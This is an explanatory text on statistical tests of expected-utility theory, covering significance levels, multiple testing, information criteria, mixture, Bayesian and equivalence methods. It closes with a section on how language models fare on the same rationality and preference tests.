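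The test compares two gaps, one between a perfect score of 1 and the dominance score, and the other between the dominance score and the expected-utility score. It does not test whether anyone maximises expected utility. Someone with a dominance score of 0.80 and an expected-utility score of 0.75 has gaps of 0.20 and 0.05, so the first gap minus the second is positive. Someone who scores 0.99 and 0.97 has gaps of 0.01 and 0.02, so the difference is negative, even though this person is much closer to expected utility.

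A positive difference is also almost automatic for people with low dominance scores. With a dominance score of 0.82, for example, the difference is negative only if the expected-utility score is below 0.64. Dembo and colleagues compared their subjects with random choosers who had similar dominance scores. Among those scoring between 0.80 and 0.85, all the real subjects and nearly all the random choosers had a positive difference. The result is more informative for the 58 subjects whose average dominance score was above 0.95. The difference was positive for 65.5% of them, compared with 4.2% of the random choosers, so these subjects were closer to expected utility than respect for dominance alone would explain.

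### What the bootstrap measures

The standard error in this test seems to measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. It comes from resampling the 1,000 pairs of scores, so it shows how much the average depends on which half-samples the computer drew, rather than how much the result would change if the subject made 50 new choices. It is roughly the spread of the half-sample differences divided by the square root of 1,000, so a researcher could make it as small as they liked by drawing more half-samples from the same 50 choices. This is an inference from the procedure Dembo and colleagues describe in their main text, where they do not discuss the problem.

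As a simplified example of what can go wrong, suppose a subject weights probabilities, which alone would give an expected-utility score of 0.94 in every half-sample. The subject also makes one mistake in 50 rounds, choosing a dominated option that wastes 10% of the budget.

- Half of the half-samples include the slip. Suppose both scores are then 0.90, so the difference between the gaps is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10.
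- The other half do not include it. The dominance score is then 1 and the expected-utility score is 0.94, so the difference is 0 − 0.06 = −0.06.

The average difference is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.08. With 1,000 half-samples, the standard error is about 0.0025, so the average is almost eight standard errors above zero and is significant at the 1% level. With 100 half-samples, the standard error would be 0.008, and the same average would just miss significance at that level. But without one slip, the difference would have been −0.06, and the verdict would have been the opposite.

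The published figures fit this explanation. The average half-sample difference was positive for 144 subjects (85.7%) and significant for all but two of them. Among the 58 subjects with the highest dominance scores, it was positive for 38 and significant for all 38. A test that allowed for the subjects' own variability would normally find fewer of the small positive differences significant.

A better standard error would probably be much larger. If the statistic were an average of 50 numbers, the spread across half-samples would be about the right standard error without being divided by anything, and it would be about 32 times as large. This is only a rough guide, because an efficiency score is not an average and can be determined by one bad choice. The finding that 143 subjects had a larger dominance gap still correctly describes their recorded choices, but the significance test provides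 little evidence about how many of them would show the same pattern in another session.

### The earlier test and its wording

The 2021 version tests more directly whether subjects depart from expected utility more than they depart from dominance. Dembo and colleagues randomly split each subject's choices into two halves 1,000 times, each time calculating the dominance score from one half and the expected-utility score from the other. They then tested whether the average difference between the two scores was zero. The difference was significant for 75.0% of subjects at the 1% level and for 79.8% at the 5% level. In the two-state data, the figures were 22.5% and 28.0%, which is further evidence that the third state makes violations of expected utility easier to detect.

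These percentages are probably too high as well, because the test treats all 1,000 splits as separate evidence even though they reuse the same 50 choices. Still, the 2021 abstract describes departures from independence as "statistically significant but minor" relative to the other departures. The 2025 abstract and the published one by Dembo and colleagues describe them only as small relative to the others. Both descriptions can be true of the same people, but a reader who saw only the later one might wrongly conclude that most subjects had passed a test of expected utility.

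### What follows for theories of choice

Dembo and colleagues conclude that the best-known alternatives to expected utility can improve on it only slightly for most people, because these theories also require consistent preferences and respect for dominance. They suggest looking for different kinds of theories, in which a person's preferences might shift with a reference point that depends on the budget, or a person might use rules of thumb that leave some options out of consideration. They also argue that because people who violate only independence still maximise a utility function, policymakers should defer to their choices more than to those of people who violate dominance or have no consistent ranking.

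Other analyses of the data support the main conclusion. One measures fit by the distance between actual and optimal purchases instead of the efficiency score. For 73.8% of subjects, the distance needed to fit expected utility is less than 50% greater than the distance needed to fit dominance. Dembo and colleagues also cite Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, who fitted specific formulas to the same choices. On average, expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in a person's choices, and the alternatives captured 85.2%.

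Defenders of the rival theories can object to comparing the gaps, because the dominance gap includes every kind of mistake, from misreading the graph to clicking in the wrong place, and no theory of preference is meant to explain those. As the example of the single slip shows, a mistake can also hide a real departure from independence. Drawing half-samples reduces this effect but does not remove it. Ellis and colleagues partly answer the objection. They compared the subjects with simulated agents and found no sign that people combined systematic departures from expected utility with frequent random violations of dominance.

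Defenders can also say that the experiment looked for probability weighting where it has little effect. All three states had a probability of one third, whereas Allais's questions depend on the difference between 99% and certainty. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2022) similarly objects that another experiment tested rank dependence where researchers already knew the effect was not strong. The odds do seem to matter, because in the Berkeley data with unequal odds, far more students respected dominance than fitted expected utility. Dembo and colleagues consider that setting poorly suited to their test, and it had few subjects. Even there, they find departures from consistency and dominance as significant as those from independence.

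Direct tests of the Allais choices continue to find violations. List and Haigh, in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, found some Allais-type behaviour among both students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, though less among the traders. Dembo and colleagues reply that the pattern is fragile, citing a review of 81 experiments that found it most likely to appear when probabilities are small or when payoffs are large and hypothetical. This fits the defenders' view that probability weighting matters mainly when probabilities are close to zero or one. If so, expected utility could approximate choices well when people divide money among equally likely states, but poorly when they insure against a rare loss.

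Subjects in the experiment also knew the odds, which people often do not know outside the laboratory. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to choices with unknown odds and compares the results with those for known odds.

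## Why the verdict moves with the significance level

Studies that test people one at a time usually report the share who count as expected-utility maximisers. This share depends on the test as well as on the people, because the researcher wrongly rejects some maximisers and fails to detect some people who depart from the theory. The significance level, α, affects how often each mistake happens.

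### The classification formula

Suppose that a fraction s of the subjects maximise expected utility, and that expected utility is the null hypothesis. The test keeps a maximiser with probability 1 − α. It misses someone who departs from the theory with probability m, which is 1 minus the test's power. On average, the share of subjects whom the researcher labels as expected-utility maximisers is

labelled share = s × (1 − α) + (1 − s) × m.

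Suppose half of the subjects are maximisers and the researcher calculates a statistic z for each person. For maximisers, z is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For everyone else the mean is 2, because their departure from the theory is twice the standard error of the estimate. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects expected utility if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. It labels 95% of the maximisers and 48% of the others as maximisers, so the share of all subjects given that label is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.48, or about 72%.

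If everyone answers four times as many questions, the standard error halves and the others' mean z rises from 2 to 4. The table shows the results for both records.

| α | Short record: others missed | Labelled share | Long record: others missed | Labelled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 63% | 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 48% | 72% | 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 72% | 85% | 8% | 53% |

With the short record, moving from the 10% level to the 1% level adds 22 percentage points to the labelled share. Fewer than five of those points come from maximisers whom the researcher no longer rejects. The rest come from people who depart from expected utility but whom the stricter test misses. With the long record, the same move adds only eight points, and all three figures are close to the true share of 50%.

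Even if there were no maximisers (s = 0), the labelled shares in the short record would be 36%, 48% and 72%, so a large labelled share does not show that any maximisers exist.

Lowering α also makes the label less informative. With the short record, 71% of people who get the label at the 10% level are really maximisers, compared with only 58% at the 1% level. These figures also depend on s. If only one subject in ten were a maximiser, fewer than one in five people given the label at the 5% level would actually be one. Monroe (2019), in *Statistical Power and the Individual Level Estimation of Risk Preferences*, likewise finds that the mix of types in the population strongly affects how likely a person's label is to be correct.

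Real tests can wrongly reject expected utility more often than their significance level implies. Monroe (2020), in *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation*, simulated expected-utility maximisers answering the lottery questions of Orme and Hey or those of Harrison and Ng. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level generally rejected expected utility for more than 5% of these agents, and often for more than 10%. The noisier the agents' choices were, the more often the test made this error.

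Monroe also reports how often the test missed one rank-dependent agent that strongly distorts probabilities. This agent treats a 10% chance of the best prize as less than 1% and a 90% chance as about 96%. The test missed the agent 30% of the time with Orme and Hey's questions and 53% of the time with Harrison and Ng's. A Wald test, which uses the standard errors of the weighting parameters, missed the agent more than 90% of the time with either set of questions. Harrison and Ng had used a Wald test to classify their subjects. Monroe concludes that subjects need to make many more choices or experimenters need to redesign the questions.

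A researcher who knew the test's error rates could calculate the true share of maximisers from the labelled share. Suppose a study labels 60% of its subjects as maximisers, and the test wrongly rejects 10% of maximisers. If it also mislabels 30% of non-maximisers as maximisers, the true share is about 50%. If it mislabels 53% of them, the true share is about 19%. This correction assumes that everyone who violates expected utility does so to the same degree. But violations vary in severity, and the test will miss mild ones more often than severe ones, so no single miss rate applies.

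The formula also shows why no single α suits every experiment. If half the subjects are maximisers, the researcher makes the fewest total mistakes by setting α at about 18% with the short record and about 3% with the long one. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances. In economics, the usual levels are conventions that don't depend on the length of the record or how much harm a wrong label would do.

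### If expected utility is only approximately true

The calculation so far divides people into exact maximisers and everyone else. Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008) argue in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity* that no theory of choice is exactly true, so the first group is empty. If expected utility is slightly wrong and choices are noisy, a researcher with enough data can reject it in favour of a wider theory at any significance level. Varian had made a similar objection to tests of exact optimisation.

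Suppose expected utility implies that someone picks the safer lottery in 60% of questions of a certain kind, but the person picks it in 61%. After 100 questions, the standard error of the observed percentage is about 5 points, and a test at the 5% level rejects the theory only slightly more often than if it were exactly true. After 10,000 questions, the standard error is half a point, and the test rejects the theory 53% of the time. After 40,000 questions, it does so 98% of the time. Testing at the 1% level only delays rejection. A test at that level rejects the theory 93% of the time after 40,000 questions and almost always after 90,000. Few people would answer so many questions, but a researcher who pools the choices of many subjects can easily have 10,000.

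This argument holds only if the wider theory can describe the departure better than expected utility can. In the earlier common-ratio example, the power function could not fit the answers any better than expected utility did, and repeating the same two questions would not have changed that.

If Hey and colleagues are right, a rejection means only that the departure was large enough to detect with the choices available. To find out whether the departure matters, a researcher has to estimate its size. With short records, however, only exaggerated estimates reach significance. If the true departure is 2 standard errors and α is 1%, an estimate has to be at least 2.58 standard errors to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 29% too large.

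If the test fails to reject expected utility, the person's departure from it was too small for this test to detect with this many choices. The result cannot show that the person fits expected utility exactly, since on this view nobody does. With 100 choices, the test can miss quite large departures.

Hey and colleagues write that statistical significance gives no information about economic significance. This seems too strong when each subject makes few choices. A test on 100 choices hardly ever detects a one-point departure, so if it rejects expected utility for half of the subjects, most of those subjects' departures are probably not tiny. But this inference assumes that the noise model is right.

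### Many people and many rival theories

A researcher who tests 100 exact maximisers at the 5% level should expect five false rejections, and has a 99% chance of at least one. These rejections matter when the researcher acts on individual verdicts, for example by giving different advice to the people who fail. They cause no new problem for the labelled share, because the formula already allows for them.

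The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. With 100 people, the researcher would test each at the 0.05% level, and the chance of wrongly rejecting even one maximiser would be at most 5%. But in the short-record example, the test would then miss 93% of the people who depart from expected utility.

A less drastic approach is to limit the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are wrong. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. The researcher lists the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit. With ten people and a target rate of 5%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. The researcher finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and rejects expected utility for that person and everyone earlier on the list.

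Suppose the ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.023, 0.045, 0.20, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.88. The fifth, 0.023, is the largest that falls within its limit, which is 0.025, so the researcher rejects expected utility for five people. An ordinary test at the 5% level would reject it for six, and the Bonferroni correction for two.

Under this procedure, the verdict on one person depends on other people's answers. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.30 and 0.35, then 0.023 would have moved up to third place, where the limit is 0.015. The researcher would then not have rejected expected utility for that person, even though that person's choices were the same. This is reasonable if the aim is a reliable list of violators, but hard to defend if the aim is to describe one person's preferences. The procedure also does not limit the number of violators among the people for whom the researcher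 does not reject the theory, so there may be many.

Testing several rival theories on each person produces verdicts that are hard to combine. Hey and colleagues compared 12 theories, which would have meant 66 pairwise tests for each of their 48 subjects, or 3,168 tests. At the 5% level, about 158 of these would be significant by chance even if no theory were better than another. One person's results can also conflict, since theory A may be significantly better than C even though A is not significantly better than B, nor B than C. A stricter α reduces chance findings but does not remove such conflicts.

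### Information criteria

Researchers often avoid significance tests by ranking theories with an information criterion. The Akaike criterion (AIC), which Orme and Hey used, subtracts one point from a theory's log-likelihood for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of choices for each parameter, which is 2.3 points for 100 choices.

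When one theory contains the other, BIC, like AIC, is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test with an implicit significance level. BIC selects the wider theory if the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds the number of extra parameters times the logarithm of the number of choices. The table compares the corresponding significance levels.

| Criterion | One extra parameter | Two extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
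| AIC | 16% | 14% |
| BIC, 50 choices | 5% | 2% |
| BIC, 100 choices | 3% | 1% |
| BIC, 1,000 choices | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Subject 28 in Hey and colleagues' experiment shows what difference this makes. Subjects bet on the colour of a ball that a machine would blow out of a glass-sided box. In most sessions they could see the pink, blue and yellow balls moving around but could not count them all, so they had to judge the odds for themselves. Each person answered 162 questions. For subject 28, the log-likelihood was −32.16 under expected utility and −30.16 under a version of prospect theory in which the weights on the three colours need not add up to 1. Expected utility imposes one restriction on that version, and the likelihood-ratio statistic is 4.00. This is above the cutoffs for AIC (2) and a test at the 5% level (3.84), which therefore favour prospect theory, but below those for BIC (5.09)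 and a test at the 1% level (6.63), which favour expected utility.

Whether subject 28 counts as an expected-utility maximiser also depends partly on whether decision field theory, another of the 12 theories, counts as a form of expected utility. As Hey and colleagues use it, the theory is expected utility with a different noise model, in which a person makes more errors when the two bets differ more from colour to colour. It has as many parameters as ordinary expected utility and a higher log-likelihood for this subject (−29.46), so both criteria rank it higher.

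A researcher who uses an information criterion doesn't have to choose α but must choose the criterion, and AIC and BIC can differ as much as tests at the 16% and 1% levels. Hey and colleagues chose BIC because they had many observations and considered AIC unreliable. In *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, Harrison and Rutström (2009) reject the premise that smaller models are better and warn against mechanically correcting for the number of parameters. They prefer to show how much each extra parameter improves the fit, as Camerer and Harless did, and let readers decide how much they value simplicity.

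BIC also only postpones the large-sample problem. Its cutoff rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, but if there is a real departure from expected utility, the test statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of choices. In the example of 60% and 61%, BIC would reject expected utility about 80% of the time after 40,000 questions.

### Mixtures of theories

The methods so far pick one theory for each person or group. A mixture model instead assumes that two theories both generate some of the choices, and estimates how much weight each deserves. The probability of each recorded choice is

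π × (its probability under expected utility) + (1 − π) × (its probability under the other theory),

and the researcher estimates π together with the parameters of both theories.

Harrison and Rutström applied this method to 9,311 choices by 158 students at the University of Central Florida. Some students chose between lotteries with gains, some between lotteries with losses, and some between lotteries with both. They estimated a weight of 0.55 on expected utility (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.69) and the remaining 0.45 on prospect theory.

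Allowing for two theories changed the estimates for prospect theory. When Harrison and Rutström assumed that prospect theory generated every choice, they estimated the weighting parameter γ at 0.91. The p-value for the hypothesis that γ is 1, which means no probability weighting, was 0.151, so a test at any usual significance level would not have rejected it. In the mixture of the two theories, the estimate fell to 0.68 and the p-value to below 0.001. Choices by people who do not weight probabilities may have diluted the effect in the first estimate.

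The weight of 0.55 could arise if about half the students always followed expected utility, or if every student followed it about half the time, so it does not show that 55% of the students maximise expected utility. Harrison and Rutström leave this open because they think the same person may follow expected utility in some tasks and not in others. They also let the weight vary with characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity, and found more support for expected utility among men than among women. But two students with the same characteristics get the same estimate however differently they chose, so the model cannot classify individuals.

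With a mixture model, the researcher doesn't have to declare one theory the winner but still has to decide which theories to include. An intermediate weight may mean that each theory describes some of the choices, or that people follow a third theory that a blend of the two happens to resemble. Harrison and Rutström trace this second reading to the economist Richard Quandt, who raised it in 1974. The results also depend on the noise model. Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making*, compared three noise models for expected utility, rank-dependent utility and a mixture of the two. The estimated preferences differed drastically between the combinations. A mixture fitted best, both on the choices used for estimation and on new ones.

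### Bayesian estimates for individuals

Bayesian methods use the data to estimate how probable different parameter values are for each person. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, applied them to Harrison and Ng's 111 subjects, who each made 80 choices between lotteries. With rank-dependent utility and the Prelec function, the usual search for the best-fitting parameters failed for 31 subjects, while the Bayesian method gave estimates for all 111.

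It does so by combining each person's choices with information about the whole group. As a simplified example, suppose γ averages 0.8 in the group with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one person's choices give an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.84, closer to the group average because the group information is more precise. With four times as many choices from that person, the standard error would be 0.1 and the combined estimate 0.90. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average shrinkage. It removes many extreme estimates that reflect only noise, but if most of the group weights probabilities, it also makes a real expected-utility maximiser appear to do so.

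Gao and colleagues do not classify anyone as an expected-utility maximiser, because a person's weighting parameters may be very uncertain even when the test finds no significant probability weighting. This uncertainty can change the verdict on whether the person should buy insurance. They use rank-dependent utility for everyone, since it includes expected utility as a special case. In Monroe's 2018 simulations of a population containing both expected-utility and rank-dependent types, treating everyone as rank-dependent gave more accurate welfare estimates on average than classifying people first.

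Stahl found that rank-dependent utility predicts badly after 50 choices, but he estimated each person separately, without shrinkage. Gao and colleagues compared estimates from only 40 of each person's 80 choices with estimates from all 80. The correlation was 0.90 for the share of the possible welfare gain that each person achieved, but only 0.68 for η, one of the two weighting parameters. Short records may therefore be good enough to judge insurance decisions but provide little evidence about whether someone weights probabilities.

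The Bayesian approach needs no cutoff unless the researcher wants to label someone as fitting or violating expected utility. Gao and colleagues' model spreads probability smoothly over the possible values of the weighting parameters, so exact expected utility, which requires both to equal 1, has probability zero whatever the person chooses. To label someone, the researcher must decide how close to 1 the parameters need to be and how probable that must be, or give exact expected utility a positive probability before seeing the choices. The researcher also has to assume that the other subjects are a good guide to the person being tested.

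### Predicting new choices

A researcher can also fit each theory to some of a person's choices and see which theory best predicts the rest. Extra parameters that fit only noise do not improve these predictions, so the researcher needs neither a significance level nor a penalty for parameters.

Hey and colleagues held back the last 10 of each subject's 162 choices, then did the same with the last 20. The theory with the best BIC predicted the held-back choices best, or tied for best, for 30 of the 48 subjects with 10 choices held back and for 24 with 20. For subject 3, prospect theory had the best BIC and predicted 8 of the 10 choices. But two simple rules, choosing the bet with the better worst outcome and choosing the bet with the better best outcome, each predicted all 10.

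Ten choices are too few to show which theory predicts better. A theory that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of predicting all 10 correctly, so the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be luck. Holding back more choices makes the comparison more reliable but leaves fewer for estimating the theories. The researcher also has to choose how to score predictions. Counting correct ones treats a theory that gave the chosen option a probability of 51% the same as one that gave it 99%, while a log-likelihood score is higher for the second theory.

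How well expected utility predicts a person's choices is a separate question from whether the person satisfies its axioms. With a short record of choices, expected utility may predict better than rank-dependent utility even for someone whose decision weights differ slightly from the stated probabilities, because estimating the weights adds more error than including them removes. This result may justify using expected utility to forecast the person's choices, but it doesn't show that the person satisfies independence.

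### Testing for approximate fit

An equivalence test checks directly whether a person's choices are close enough to expected utility. The researcher first sets a margin, such as a γ between 0.9 and 1.1. The null hypothesis is that γ lies outside this margin, so a person passes only if the evidence supports approximate fit. At the 5% level, a person passes if the 90% confidence interval for γ lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the researcher runs two one-sided tests at 5%, one at each end of the margin.

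Four made-up people show how the result can differ from that of an ordinary test of whether γ equals 1.

| Estimate of γ | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Equivalence test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.90 to 1.04 | Keeps expected utility | Pass |
| 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.77 to 1.17 | Keeps expected utility | Fail |
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.93 to 0.97 | Rejects expected utility | Pass |
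| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.62 to 0.78 | Rejects expected utility | Fail |

The second person's record is too imprecise to show anything, yet this person would pass an ordinary test and count as a maximiser. The third person departs only slightly from the theory but fails the ordinary test because their record is long enough to make the departure detectable. An equivalence test avoids this large-sample problem because, as the record grows, people inside the margin become more likely to pass and people outside it more likely to fail.

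When Harrison and Rutström assume that prospect theory generates every choice, their estimate resembles the second person's. They estimate γ at 0.911 with a standard error of 0.061, which gives a 90% interval from 0.81 to 1.01. The ordinary test does not reject the hypothesis of no probability weighting (γ = 1), but the equivalence test does not support the claim that γ is even close to 1.

The verdict still depends on the significance level. At the 1% level, the first person's interval would widen to between 0.88 and 1.06, and this person would fail. Lowering the significance level makes the test harder to pass whenever the burden of proof is on the claim of rationality.

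The main new choice is the margin, and a margin that looks narrow may allow differences that matter. In the earlier insurance example, someone with an r of 0.61 and no probability weighting should pay at most $2.07 for cover. With the same r, the limit would be $2.57 if γ were 0.9 and $1.76 if it were 1.1. The limits for two people inside the margin could therefore differ by 81 cents on a policy whose fair price is $1.50.

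The researcher could instead set the margin in money, for example by requiring that probability weighting change the maximum the person should pay by no more than 10 cents. This margin is easier to justify because it depends on what the label is for. But γ would have to lie between about 0.975 and 1.03. A person's estimate would need a standard error below about 0.017 to have any chance of passing. Harrison and Rutström's standard error was more than three times as large, even with over 9,000 choices from 158 people.

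## What the tests find in language models

A large language model is a program that writes text one short piece at a time, after training on a huge collection of text. Economists and computer scientists have given such models many of the tests they designed for people. A model can answer thousands of questions cheaply and without getting tired, so short records should be less of a problem than they are with students. But it is less clear what counts as one agent, because a model's choices can change with its version, the wording of the question, and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

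### Choices from budgets

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran an early test on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model divided budgets in four domains, producing 100 sets of choices in each. The choices satisfied GARP exactly in 95 sets for risk, 89 for time, 81 for sharing with others and 92 for food. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that the average efficiency score was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

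Someone who always puts the whole budget into the same account also satisfies GARP, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the model responded to prices. The model's responses were more sensible than those of their human subjects. Simulated random choosers scored below both the model and the human subjects. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) applied the efficiency score to four families of models. GPT and DeepSeek scored above people, while Llama and Qwen were roughly in the human range.

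These scores don't show that a model maximises expected utility, because GARP doesn't take probabilities into account. Andrews adds that the 2023 test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes GARP easier to satisfy. All 100 sets of choices came from a single model, so the score of 95 out of 100 measures how reliably that model passed, not how many models would pass.

### A significance test on 39 models

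*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) used a much harder design. Each model rated five moral statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, the model had to pick one of 100 listed combinations of answers, each of which used up a budget of 12 points. In some rounds, agreement with the first statement used twice as many points as agreement with the others. In other rounds, disagreement used points. The wording of the prompt stayed the same throughout.

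The null hypothesis was random choice. For each model, Seror simulated 1,000 records by drawing options at random from the lists the model had seen. A model passed at the 5% level if at most 5% of these records had an efficiency score at least as high as its own.

| α | Models that passed | Passes expected if all 39 chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 7 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 |

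If 39 independent models all chose at random, the probability of seven or more passes at the 5% level would be about 0.3%. Some of the models therefore probably did not choose at random, although several were versions of one another and so not independent. The test provides much weaker evidence about which ones. None would pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target rate of 5%. The smallest p-value was 0.006, and its limit would be 0.0013.

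The scores were low. The highest was 0.417, for an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so every model would fail a fixed cutoff of 0.90. Seror warns that the scores understate consistency, because the 100 listed options may not have included the one a consistent chooser wanted. A pass still shows only that a model was less inconsistent than most random choosers. The output of one Mistral model described its answer as "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

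The same score could also lead to different verdicts. Llama 3.2 1B passed at the 5% level with a score of 0.333, but five other models with that score failed, because each model was compared with its own set of random records. The data date from October 2024, and the developers have since replaced these models.

### The scores behind a one-letter answer

When a language model must answer A or B, it first calculates a score for each possible piece of text and then draws its answer at random. The odds are

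P(A) / P(B) = exp[(score of A − score of B) / temperature].

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the same formula, the logit, to model noise in people's choices. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, but it describes exactly how a language model draws its answer. It is still an assumption that the scores reflect how much the model values the options.

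In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models that answered without reasoning first. Each question offered two portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies). Seven models had public weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly. For the other five, they estimated the odds mainly by asking each question 20 to 50 times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than those five. The table shows three of the six measures for some of the models. A score of 1 is perfect, and Buchanan and Foster set no pass mark.

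| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

When A and B described the same portfolio, GPT-4o chose the same letter more than 99% of the time on average. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but the order can also decide the answer when one is only slightly better. The researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results to remove this effect. The transitivity scores therefore describe a model's averaged preferences, which may not match the answer a user gets by asking once.

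The last column concerns adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two, which should not change the odds between them. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. GPT-4o's score of 0.301 corresponds to a change in the odds between the original two by a factor of about 5.6. The experiment did not test the independence axiom, which is a different requirement about mixtures of lotteries.

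All 12 models had a perfect score for favouring a portfolio with a higher return and a lower standard deviation. This preference is weaker than respecting first-order stochastic dominance. For example, a sure $51 has a higher average payoff and less risk than a coin toss for $100 or nothing, but it does not dominate the toss, because the toss can pay more than $51.

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a quadratic utility function, which gives each portfolio the value

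return − β × (standard deviation² + return²).

A positive β means risk aversion. Every model's β was positive, with estimates from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and the other has 10% and 30%. On the published estimates, GPT-4o would pick the safer portfolio about 61% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 38%. The formula fits the directly observed scores well, but this is not a test of expected utility, because the models never saw a lottery with stated probabilities and the researchers did not fit a wider theory, such as rank-dependent utility, for comparison.

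They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 or 0.0045. On new questions, the estimates of β were 0.000087 (standard error 0.000003) and 0.00456 (0.000017). Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but these standard errors put both outside. By an ordinary significance test, the training missed both targets, although the second estimate is only 1.3% too high.

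### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether one utility function could explain the choices. They concluded that more capable models have more coherent values. They also examined whether the utilities had the expected-utility property. In Andrews's summary of the result, larger models largely satisfy the axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals.

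Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same method on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, most of which already have successors. The choices covered four domains, which were religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved in some group. They used a Thurstonian noise model, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, so a language model is more likely to choose the outcome with the higher average. They fitted utilities for each language model in each domain and used them to predict held-out choices. All 28 fits passed the 85% accuracy threshold, with a mean of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

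Choices between sure outcomes test expected utility less strictly than choices between lotteries. Suppose a model always prefers outcome A to B and B to C. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 predict every choice, as do utilities of 10, 1 and 0. B is better than a coin toss between A and C, which has an expected utility of 5, only under the first set, but choices between sure outcomes cannot show which set is right. If the choices are noisy, their frequencies give some information about the distances between utilities, but only if the noise model is correct. The method also cannot detect probability weighting. Someone who makes the Allais choices prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing, so their choices between sure sums fit a utility function.

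High accuracy is also fairly easy to achieve, because most randomly chosen pairs are far apart in the ranking. Suppose an agent ranks 100 outcomes but chooses by coin toss between any two within ten places of each other. A researcher who knew the ranking would still predict about 90% of the agent's choices.

### Whether the fitted utilities affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman next tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which text was better without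 seeing the outcomes.

The table compares this with three other changes to the prompt. It gives the average share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the first text won.

| Comparison | Wins for the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
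| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The appeal for effort clearly improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The high-ranked outcome did not clearly improve the texts in any combination.

The average result rules out a large effect across these models, but the results for single models are less precise. Each combination had at most 300 comparisons. After the correction for 28 tests, the high-ranked side had to win about 59% of those comparisons for the effect to count as clear, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in one model.

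The result also does not refute expected utility. If effort does not lower a model's utility and both outcomes are better than no funding, an expected-utility maximiser should do its best for either. In three of the four domains, both outcomes saved lives. But then the models should also have written better texts for a highly ranked outcome than when no outcome was stated, since the appeal for effort showed that better texts were possible. Zhou and Ackerman report that they did not. The fitted utilities therefore seem to describe how the models answer one kind of question, and may not be goals that they pursue in other tasks.

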